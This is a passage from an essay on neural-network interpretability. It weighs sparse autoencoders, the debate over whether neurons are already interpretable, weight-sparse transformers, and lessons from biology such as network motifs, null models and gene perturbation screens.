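The part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct might be noise that happens to be useful or structure that the dictionary cannot express. We cannot tell which from the size of the error. Better dictionaries may have narrowed the gap since 2024, but features do not seem to solve the problem of reuse. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 with autoencoder features as the components, the circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

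Researchers can also find structure where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and standard statistical methods detected a response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites similar results for neural networks. Sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A plausible label for a feature or a neuron is therefore weak evidence until someone has used it to make a prediction that could have failed.

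### The argument that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. Early researchers had found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. They concluded that networks were storing features in superposition, and turned to autoencoders to separate them. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe. Cammarata proposes a different one. His argument deserves some weight because he helped discover the original examples, but he also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and would benefit if he were right.

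Much of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Chris Olah's group found the curve detectors. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, which neurons in the large versions divided into particular kinds of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network that is short of neurons should instead combine unrelated features in the same neurons.

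According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest that summarised MIT Technology Review's reporting on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars was responding to a V shape common to both. A well-known circuit appeared to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

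For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and he calls each sign a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

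Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from earlier ones during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think these functions were unrelated.

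I think the retrained InceptionV1 is the strongest part of the argument, because only the architecture changed and the neurons became much easier to interpret. The audit is harder to assess. The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects better tools and newer models as well as a new view of what counts as one function, and Cammarata says the number depends on where the threshold is set. One neuron in the audit responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether that is one function or several is partly a matter of taste. Recursive generalization makes this problem worse, since a patient investigator can connect almost any two ideas by a chain of small steps. Researchers can guard against this by tracking how the neuron develops during training, as Cammarata did with some of his examples, and checking that the steps happened in that order.

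### The critics and the measurements that followed

The essay drew sharp objections within days. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that he also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that his team had already moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards directly solving practical safety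 problems. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's complaint was fair in October, but three weeks later Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions on any given token depend mostly on a small minority of these neurons.

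They then studied what those neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later ones use its output, rather than by asking whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to their function. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

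Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado, for example, doesn't look much like random text. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron, which damages the network's predictions, and then put back activations that a model guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That is good evidence that the descriptions capture something about what the neurons do, because such a result is much harder to get by accident than a plausible label.

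Other groups have found support for parts of this picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from MLP neurons were as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, and did not require training a second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is simple. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

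*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that the neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gave a less complete and less interpretable account of the network than the directions along which its activations vary most. Cammarata might reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, is an old design that learned badly in its deeper layers.

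*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenged Tigges and colleagues more directly, pointing out that their sparsity figures all came from one model. The group tested 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, though only 1.4-fold in one.

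inneratom-ai also found that part of the cleanness in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router. Neurons in an expert look selective partly because the router sends them only certain tokens, and grouping the tokens by a simple statistical method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not run this check on the model from the Goodfire study. It did find that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which handles every token, out of the ablation. Counting that expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a better ranking would need only 12%. These corrections leave the model fairly sparse, but less strikingly so.

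Both the loss and the descriptions also depend on the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests running the same tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An average over ordinary text can look good even if the neurons behave quite differently in these cases, which are often the ones overseers worry about.

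### Training networks that come apart

If ordinary training produces networks that are hard to divide, engineers could try to train networks that are easier to divide. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and kept nearly all the weights at zero by zeroing all but the largest in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

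They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it while every other part stayed frozen at its average activation. These sets, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the rest of the network was not also doing the task.

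The smallest circuits are easy to describe. One model, for example, has a circuit for closing strings in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened them. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects the opening mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

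A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that the circuit captured something not limited to sparse networks. This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a surprising failure.

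Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Even so, the parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and tracing them without knowing the task in advance would probably be difficult.

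Sparse models need extra computation partly because present training methods leave many of their neurons unused and programmers have had little time to write efficient software for them. The rest could be a sign that entangled networks compute more efficiently, in which case competition would push developers towards networks that are hard to divide into parts.

Gao and colleagues also tried a use of the method that needs less computation. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, and trained translators to convert activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark. A second experiment, on when to write a colon, worked less well. They suggest training such a sparse model on a narrow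 but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, where an incomplete explanation would still be useful.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% and Cammarata's figure of 90% conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata counted the neurons whose function someone could name, while Hilton estimated how much of the model's inner workings researchers understand. A person could know what every neuron responds to and still have little idea what the network will do, just as someone who knows the rule of a cellular automaton may be unable to predict its patterns.

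One obstacle is the number of neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a token. Describing each in 15 words would take more than four million words, without covering how the neurons affect one another. That many neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but researchers have to find the ones that do, usually by ablating parts in combination. Ablating neurons one at a time may also understate their importance, because other components sometimes compensate.

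Tigges and colleagues simulated a single neuron from its description while the rest of the model ran normally, and this repaired 73% of the damage from ablating that neuron. If researchers simulated thousands of neurons at once, each would pass its errors to the next layer, where they might cancel out or build up. Measuring how well the model still predicts text with all of those neurons replaced would be a much better test of whether the descriptions explain the network.

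MLP neurons are also only part of a transformer, and attention heads need their own explanation. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about the neurons but expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater. If that is right, the neurons may be readable while the residual stream that connects them is not. We would then know what a neuron responds to, but not how the network combined earlier results to produce that response.

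Shone and Dunlap's work on facts shows that readable neurons can still be useful. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so an engineer could not edit the fact in a single place. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so an investigator could see roughly which concepts the model was using. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they put such neurons to practical use without explaining the whole network. They chose neurons by reading what each one does. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model.

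## Surveys of structure: network motifs

We can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons act together. Some biologists had the same problem with genes, and tried ignoring what individual genes do and studying only which genes act on which others. If the same small wiring pattern appears in many places, understanding it once helps with understanding every instance. Biologists call such patterns network motifs, and they judge how frequent a pattern is by comparison with randomised networks, which are called the null model.

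### Counting loops in a bacterium

The standard method comes from *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002), and its best-known application is to the bacterium *E. coli*. Bacteria regulate their genes with transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA near a gene and change how fast the cell makes that gene's product. Genes also encode the transcription factors, so we can draw a graph with an arrow from gene X to gene Y if X's protein regulates Y. The *E. coli* graph had 424 nodes and 519 arrows.

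Arrows can connect three nodes in 13 different ways, and the first step is to have a program count how often each one occurs in the graph. In one of these patterns, the feed-forward loop, X regulates Y, and X and Y both regulate Z, so X acts on Z both directly and through Y. Milo and colleagues found 40 of these loops in *E. coli*.

Forty loops may or may not be more than chance would produce, because a few genes regulate many others and these hubs create some loops by accident. The second step is therefore to shuffle the arrows while keeping every node's number of incoming and outgoing arrows the same. One way is to pick two arrows at random, say A to B and C to D, and swap their targets so that they run from A to D and C to B, skipping the swap if either new arrow already exists. Thousands of swaps produce one randomised network. For patterns of four nodes, Milo and colleagues also kept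 the number of each three-node pattern fixed, so that a larger pattern would not look significant merely because it contained a feed-forward loop.

The third step is to compare the real count with the randomised ones, using the z-score

$$z = \frac{N_{\text{real}} - \text{mean}(N_{\text{random}})}{\text{SD}(N_{\text{random}})}$$

where SD is the standard deviation, the typical spread of the randomised counts. Over 1,000 randomised versions of the *E. coli* graph, the mean was 7 loops and the standard deviation was 3, which gives a z-score of about 10. Yeast had 70 loops where the shuffled networks had about 11. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* had a much smaller excess, 125 against 90. In food webs, where the arrows run from predator to prey, the loop was rarer than chance would predict. Milo and colleagues suggested that motifs might separate networks that process information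 from networks that carry energy.

The size of an excess depends on what the shuffle preserves. In *Book Review* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth quotes a different comparison from a textbook by Uri Alon, whose group did the *E. coli* work. The real network has 42 loops, and a random one has 1.7 ± 1.3. Scattering the arrows without preserving the hubs gives about the same random count, since the expected number of loops is then roughly $(519/424)^3 \approx 1.8$. Preserving the hubs raises the expected number to 7. The loop is a motif under either shuffle, but its z-score falls from about 31 to about 10 when the hubs are preserved.

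### What the loop can do

A pattern's high count does not show what the pattern is for. In *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, Mangan and Alon distinguish eight types of loop, because each of the three arrows can either activate or repress its target. The direct and indirect routes have the same effect on Z in a coherent loop and opposite effects in an incoherent one. According to the course text *Analysis of feedforward loops*, the type in which all three arrows activate makes up about 46% of the loops in *E. coli*.

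Suppose that a loop of this type receives a signal that activates X, and that Z turns on only when both X and Y are active. Let $y$ be the amount of Y's protein in the cell, $Y$ the steady level it would eventually reach, and $a$ the rate at which the cell removes it. At the steady level, production has to balance removal, so the cell must be making the protein at a rate of $aY$. The amount therefore changes as

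$$\frac{dy}{dt} = aY - ay$$

and, starting from zero, it grows as $y(t) = Y(1 - e^{-at})$. Z can turn on once $y$ reaches an activation threshold $K$. Setting $y(T) = K$ and solving for the delay gives

$$T = \frac{1}{a}\ln\left[\frac{1}{1 - K/Y}\right]$$

If the protein has a half-life of 30 minutes, then $a = \ln 2/30$ per minute. If the threshold is half the steady level, the logarithm is $\ln 2$, and the delay is exactly 30 minutes. A signal that lasts 20 minutes brings the protein to only 37% of its steady level, so Z never turns on. When a long signal ends, Z's production stops at once because Z needs X as well as Y. Green and colleagues describe the loop as a persistence detector, which keeps a cell from wasting energy making proteins in response to a stray chemical signal.

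The filter's delay ranges from under five minutes with a threshold at 10% of the steady level to about 100 minutes with a threshold at 90%. The filter fails to block two 20-minute signals separated by a 10-minute gap, because some of the protein from the first signal is still there when the second arrives. Z turns on about 15 minutes into the second signal.

In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested the prediction in living *E. coli*, using the genes that let the bacterium digest the sugar arabinose. They attached a fluorescent reporter protein and found a delay when the signal appeared but not when it stopped. This is much better evidence about function than a high z-score, because the experiment could have shown no difference between the two cases. Green and colleagues note that other biologists have cautioned against assuming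 that motifs work so independently in more complex organisms.

### One diagram, several behaviours

The derivation depended on how Z combines its inputs, not only on the wiring. If Z needs only one of X and Y, the same wiring turns Z on as soon as the signal arrives and keeps it on through short gaps, instead of filtering out short signals. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark made a broader version of this objection in 2006. They studied the bi-fan, another common motif, in which two genes each regulate the same two targets. Its behaviour varied so much with the strengths and rates of the interactions that they doubted whether one could infer a function from the structure at all.

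Cells also can't set those strengths and rates freely. Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, point out that cells often control a circuit through small molecules that bind to its transcription factors. With the values in their example, these molecules could vary a factor's effective binding strength to DNA about a thousandfold. The binding strengths at which a circuit has two stable states, and so can act as a memory, may lie partly or wholly outside that range. A biologist who knew only the wiring could therefore predict a switch that the cell can't use.

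Despite these objections, motifs are still of some use for choosing what to study. Each motif suggests a short list of possible functions, and experimenters can measure which one a particular cell uses. But a motif covers only part of the network. The forty feed-forward loops in the *E. coli* graph contain at most 120 of its 519 arrows, less than a quarter.

### Problems with the null model

A large z-score shows that the shuffling procedure is unlikely to have produced the real network. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (*Comment on "Network Motifs"*, 2004) object that many other processes could have produced it without any selection for motifs. For example, neurons in *C. elegans* connect mostly to nearby neurons, but the shuffle ignores distance. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built a toy network of 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with distant pairs less likely to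 be connected. The network had a significant excess of the feed-forward loop and of both four-node motifs that Milo and colleagues had highlighted in the worm, although it was not built to favour any of them.

They also grew networks one node at a time, with each new node more likely to connect to nodes that already had many connections. Feed-forward loops were always significantly more common than in the shuffled networks when every arrow ran from an older node to a newer one, but significantly rarer when the directions were random.

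Agreement between networks can also be misleading. *Analysis of feedforward loops* reports that transcription networks from *E. coli*, yeast and another bacterium have nearly identical profiles of z-scores, with feed-forward loops too common and three simpler patterns too rare. Much of this agreement follows arithmetically from the shuffle, which fixes the number of each of three kinds of pairs of arrows: those that leave the same node, those that enter the same node, and those that pass through a node one after the other. Each feed-forward loop uses up one pair of each kind, so where feedback is rare, every additional loop leaves one fewer of each simpler pattern. Any network with an excess of feed-forward loops and no other peculiarity would have the same profile.

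Michael Lynch, an evolutionary biologist, has argued more generally that mutation and chance can produce the features of gene networks that others attribute to natural selection. For example, gene duplication can create a bi-fan. If two transcription factors regulate a gene and the cell accidentally copies that gene along with its control region, the two factors now regulate two targets. Selection may later preserve or remove the pattern, but it was not needed to create it. To understand a network, a motif's origin matters less than what the motif does now, but the origin does matter when the only evidence that a motif has a function is that it is common.

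### Whether evolved systems are opaque

Motifs are also evidence in a dispute about whether people can understand systems that were not designed to be understood. Wentworth recalls a biologist who used simulated evolution to design an electronic circuit and asked an engineer what it did. The engineer refused to analyze it because it had not been designed for people to understand. Wentworth once took the same view of organisms and deep neural networks, but changed his mind largely because of Alon's textbook.

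Some of his evidence is statistical. Apart from genes that regulate themselves, the *E. coli* network has almost no feedback loops, and most of its genes have at most one regulator. The rest concerns designs that a cell needs in order to work reliably. For instance, a cell detects chemicals outside it with receptors, but the number of receptors varies by chance, and a simple detector with 20% more of them would register a signal 20% too strong. Cells can avoid this if the same receptors both activate and deactivate a signal molecule. If there are $R$ receptors, and $p$ and $q$ are the rates of activation and deactivation per receptor, the share of signal molecules that are active settles at

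$$\frac{pR}{pR + qR} = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

and the number of receptors cancels out. The deactivating step looks wasteful until one knows about this problem. Wentworth also describes a brute-force search for chemical systems that could lay out a body plan reliably. Only a few small regions of the possible settings worked, and they all used a similar mechanism.

The argument from reliable designs is better because it does not rely on a null model. If only a few designs can do a job, an investigator who knows the job can look for those designs. This argument is harder to apply to a language model, whose jobs are rarely specified so exactly. The scale also differs. *E. coli* has about 300 transcription factors, while the largest Gemma 3 model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to process a single token.

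A commenter on the review replied that textbooks are more likely to include mechanisms that researchers already understand, so the book is weak evidence about the rest. Wentworth answered that some systems will remain unexplained until biology is finished, and that this does not make them opaque. He agreed that repeated failure to understand a system would be evidence that it is opaque. Another commenter saw the same bias in the *E. coli* map, because it contains only the interactions that biologists have detected, and complicated ones are harder to detect. A third pointed out that "spaghetti" code is hard to follow because its parts depend on one another, even though programmers do not write it at random. A network can also be far from random and still be tangled, so high z-scores alone do not show that people can understand it.

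### Recurring patterns in neural networks

In 2020 Chris Olah's interpretability group listed several "circuit motifs" that it kept finding in image classifiers, such as families of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. The group credited the idea of motifs to systems biology.

The most famous recurring pattern in language models is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue sequences it has already seen. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token's vector a record of the previous token, so the vector for "Dalloway" contains a record of "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there to the output. Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism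 in two-layer transformers. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads appear in transformers of many sizes. The heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier text to predict what follows.

McDougall and colleagues described a second pattern, copy suppression, in 2023. When the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict a token that has already occurred in the text, one attention head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's score. They estimated that copy suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

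Researchers identified both patterns by what the heads do, without counting small wiring patterns or comparing them with a shuffled network. Induction heads recur across models, whereas a motif recurs within one network more often than chance would predict. In some ways the evidence for induction heads is stronger than a z-score, since researchers can ablate them and see which abilities the model loses. But a model may have only a few induction heads among hundreds of heads, so understanding them does not make the description of the model much shorter.

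### What a fair motif count would need

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of motif counts in attribution graphs against a null model. The feed-forward loop would be a poor motif to start with, because the residual stream connects every component to all later ones, so any three components that run one after another form a loop. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Heads in the same layer cannot read one another's output, but the remaining connections still form 503,932 feed-forward loops. Shuffling the connections does not produce a useful null model, because every permitted connection is already present and only one arrangement is possible. The standard deviation of the count is therefore zero, and the z-score is undefined.

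To count motifs in a transformer, researchers would have to keep only the connections that carry a strong influence, and the order of the layers would still bias the count. If one arrow joins each pair of three nodes in a random direction, six of the eight possible arrangements are feed-forward loops and the other two are cycles. In a transformer, all the arrows run from earlier layers to later ones, so every such triangle is a feed-forward loop. Comparing the transformer with shuffled networks that allow backward arrows would therefore tend to make these loops look overrepresented, even if the transformer's parameters were random. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues found a similar bias in networks they grew with arrows running from older nodes to newer ones.

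A fair null model would preserve the order of the layers, the number of strong connections into and out of each component, and the difference between attention heads and MLP blocks. If components in neighbouring layers tend to influence each other more, it should preserve that too, just as a null model for the worm should account for distance. In attribution graphs, the shuffle also has to respect the order of the text, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers prune these graphs to the nodes that matter for the answer, and would have to prune the randomised graphs in the same way, because pruning makes routes converge on the output whatever the model is doing. Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model would show which patterns come from the architecture alone.

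Researchers would still have to work out the function of a motif that passed these tests, and could not simply take it from biology. The delay in *E. coli* comes from a protein building up over minutes, and nothing builds up like that while a transformer computes its output for one token. Other resemblances may be more useful, such as copy suppression, which is rather like an incoherent loop because the earlier layers raise a token's score directly but lower it through the suppressing head. Researchers could look for other places where a direct and an indirect route have opposite effects on a token's score, and ablate the indirect one to see whether the score rises.

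*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026), the one recent study with "motifs" in its title, uses graphs to describe the text around a model's features, not the connections inside the model. The study drew a separate graph for each of 2,048 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. The nodes were the 30 tokens that occurred most often near places where the feature was strongly active, and the edges joined tokens that occurred near one another there. The study then sorted the features into ten clusters with similar graphs and checked whether features in the same cluster responded to the same broad type of token, such as symbols or letters.

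When the features were clustered by their graphs, an average of 76.0% matched the majority type in their cluster. A simpler method, which compared only how often each token occurred near each feature, reached 85.4%. About 75% of the features were of the symbolic type, so putting them all in one cluster would have scored almost as well as using the graphs. The graphs did produce one cluster made up mostly of features for letters, which did not emerge from comparing the features' directions in the model, but the token counts separated those features even better. These results give little reason to prefer graphs when a list of tokens is available. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts and do not claim to have found mechanisms.

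### Whether training favours separate modules

Motifs would be more useful if they sat inside modules that people could study one at a time. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Alon investigated where modules come from by simulating the evolution of small logic circuits that had to compute a function of four inputs. When the goal stayed the same, the circuits usually had no clear modules. The researchers then alternated between two goals built from the same parts. Both required the circuit to check whether the first two inputs differed and whether the last two differed, but one required both pairs to differ and the other required at least one. The circuits that evolved had a separate module for each check, contained network motifs, and could adapt to a switch of goals by changing a few connections. Small neural networks evolved to recognise patterns gave similar results, but alternating between goals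 with no parts in common did not produce modules.

Language models train on text that shares subproblems in this way, since predicting both recipes and court rulings requires grammar. But the goal in the simulation changed only about every 20 generations, which gave a population time to adapt to each one. In ordinary training, each batch of text changes the parameters only slightly, and the long-run goal of predicting the whole mixture stays the same. Developers train models in stages, first on general text and then on instructions or problems to solve, but they usually go through the stages once instead of alternating between them. Li and Subramani's results also suggest that ordinary training does not produce clean modules, at least among attention heads and MLP blocks.

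Penalizing connections may produce modules better than changing the goals does. In 2013 Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks on a fixed task with a penalty for each connection, and modules appeared. Gao and colleagues limited connections much more severely in their weight-sparse transformers, which yielded small circuits but required a lot of computation. Alternating goals might require less. Researchers could train two identical small transformers on the same tasks, chosen to share subtasks, with one trained on a constant mixture and the other on long alternating blocks. They could then compare how much ablating one task's circuit harms performance on the other tasks.

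## Controlled interventions: perturbation screens

Biologists usually find out what a part does by disturbing it, although counting patterns in a wiring diagram can suggest an answer. In a perturbation screen, they disturb thousands of parts in the same way, then group the parts whose disturbance has similar effects.

A screen gives each part a profile, a row of numbers showing its effect on every measurement. Suppose that ablating either of two attention heads makes a model worse at closing brackets and quotation marks but doesn't affect its French or arithmetic. The two heads probably contribute to the same process, even if nobody knows how that process works. An investigator who understands one of them therefore has a reasonable first guess about the other. Because screens don't require a prior hypothesis about any particular head, they suit systems with too many parts to study individually.

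### Knocking out genes in pairs

More than 80% of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time without killing the cell. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* takes this as a sign that the cell is highly redundant. If two genes can each do the other's job, both will look unimportant in a screen of single knockouts. Geneticists therefore also knock out genes in pairs and compare the result with what they would expect from the single knockouts.

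Let $f(a)$ be the fitness of a strain that lacks gene $a$, measured by the size of its colonies as a fraction of the normal size. If two genes act independently, losing one should slow growth by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, so the expected fitness of the double mutant is $f(a)f(b)$. The interaction between the genes, also called epistasis, is the difference between the observed and the expected fitness:

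$$e = f(ab) - f(a)f(b)$$

For example, if one knockout leaves 90% of normal growth and the other leaves 80%, the double mutant should have 72%. If it has 40%, the interaction is −0.32, perhaps because each gene can compensate for the loss of the other. If it has 80%, the interaction is +0.08. This can happen when both genes belong to one pathway, because the first knockout has already broken the pathway, so the second can do little further harm.

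Michael Costanzo and colleagues measured this quantity for most pairs of yeast genes in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016). They built more than 23 million double mutants, using an automated system that crosses a strain carrying one mutation with a large array of strains carrying others. Yeast dies without its essential genes, so for these they used versions that fail only at higher temperatures. About 550,000 pairs had negative interactions and about 350,000 had positive ones, together roughly 4% of the double mutants.

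*Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2018) reports that only about 1,000 of yeast's 6,000 genes are essential on their own. But yeast also dies, or nearly dies, when it loses both genes in any of about 10,000 pairs of non-essential genes. Single knockouts would miss all of these pairs, because yeast survives losing either gene alone.

The interactions also helped to show what genes do, because genes in the same pathway or protein complex tended to have similar interaction profiles. When Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes by profile, the small groups matched complexes and pathways, the larger groups they formed matched broad processes such as cell division, and the largest matched compartments of the cell. The match with complexes and pathways that biologists had identified in other ways is much better evidence than the hierarchy itself,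 since a computer can sort any set of profiles into a hierarchy. The match is especially good evidence because the measurements were only colony sizes.

### Recording more than growth

Cells can grow slowly for many reasons, and colony size does not distinguish between them. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) disturbed genes one at a time but recorded far more about each cell. They used viruses to deliver short guide sequences into human leukaemia cells, where each guide directed a repressor protein to a particular gene. They then sequenced the RNA in individual cells to identify the gene the guide had targeted and measure how active the cell's other genes were.

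Their main screen covered all 9,866 genes that these cells express. Together with two smaller screens, one in a different cell type, it produced data from more than 2.5 million cells, typically over 100 per gene. Repressing a gene significantly changed the activity of others in 31.1% of cases. Guides designed to target nothing did so in 1.9% of cases, so false positives can explain only a small part of the result. For at least 771 of the genes that had an effect, repression made almost no difference to growth, so a growth screen would have missed them.

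Replogle and colleagues then compared the profiles of the 1,973 genes with the strongest effects. The median correlation between profiles was 0.10 across all pairs of these genes, but 0.61 for pairs whose proteins belong to the same complex. The profiles fell into 64 clusters, most of which had a recognisable function. Ten poorly understood genes had profiles like those of genes that help to build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. The researchers repressed each of the ten in a separate experiment and found that nine were needed for normal ribosome production.

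They also found structure inside a known complex, Integrator, which helps to process RNA. Its 14 core subunits fell into several groups, although the researchers had expected them all to have similar profiles. One group also contained an uncharacterised gene, *C7orf26*. When the researchers purified the gene's protein together with the three Integrator subunits in its group, the four formed a stable complex. Clustering in a screen only suggests that proteins work together, and an experiment like this can confirm it.

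The profiles depended on the type of cell. When the researchers repressed the same gene in leukaemia cells and in retinal cells, the median correlation between the two profiles was only 0.23, compared with 0.50 for leukaemia cells sampled on two different days. The choice of analysis matters too. Celik, Hütter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Building, benchmarking, and exploring perturbative maps of transcriptional and morphological data* that turning such profiles into a map of gene relationships involves many technical choices, and they propose benchmarks for judging the maps. Biologists can check a map against thousands of known relationships, whereas interpretability researchers have far fewer components with an established function to check against.

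### Interactions in a network's loss

For a neural network, the usual measure of damage is the increase in loss. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding losses. If $\Delta L(a)$ is the increase in loss from ablating component $a$, the interaction between $a$ and $b$ is

$$I(a,b) = \Delta L(ab) - \Delta L(a) - \Delta L(b)$$

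This is the yeast formula on a logarithmic scale. If we define a network's fitness as $f = e^{-\Delta L}$, then $I$ is zero exactly when the yeast score $e$ is zero. Otherwise $I$ and $e$ have opposite signs, because higher loss means lower fitness.

Suppose that ablating either of two heads alone raises the loss by 0.05, and that ablating both raises it by 1.5. If their effects were independent, ablating both would raise the loss by 0.10, so the interaction is 1.4. Losing one head lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 5%, and losing both lowers it by 78%. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time and kept only those that raised the loss by more than 0.1 would discard both, although the model needs at least one of them to perform well.

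Neuroscientists have found this pattern in animals. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on an area of the mouse brain that is active in both hemispheres while the mouse prepares to move. When the experimenters briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. Silencing one side at a time would not have shown that the two sides were partly redundant and that each could restore the other.

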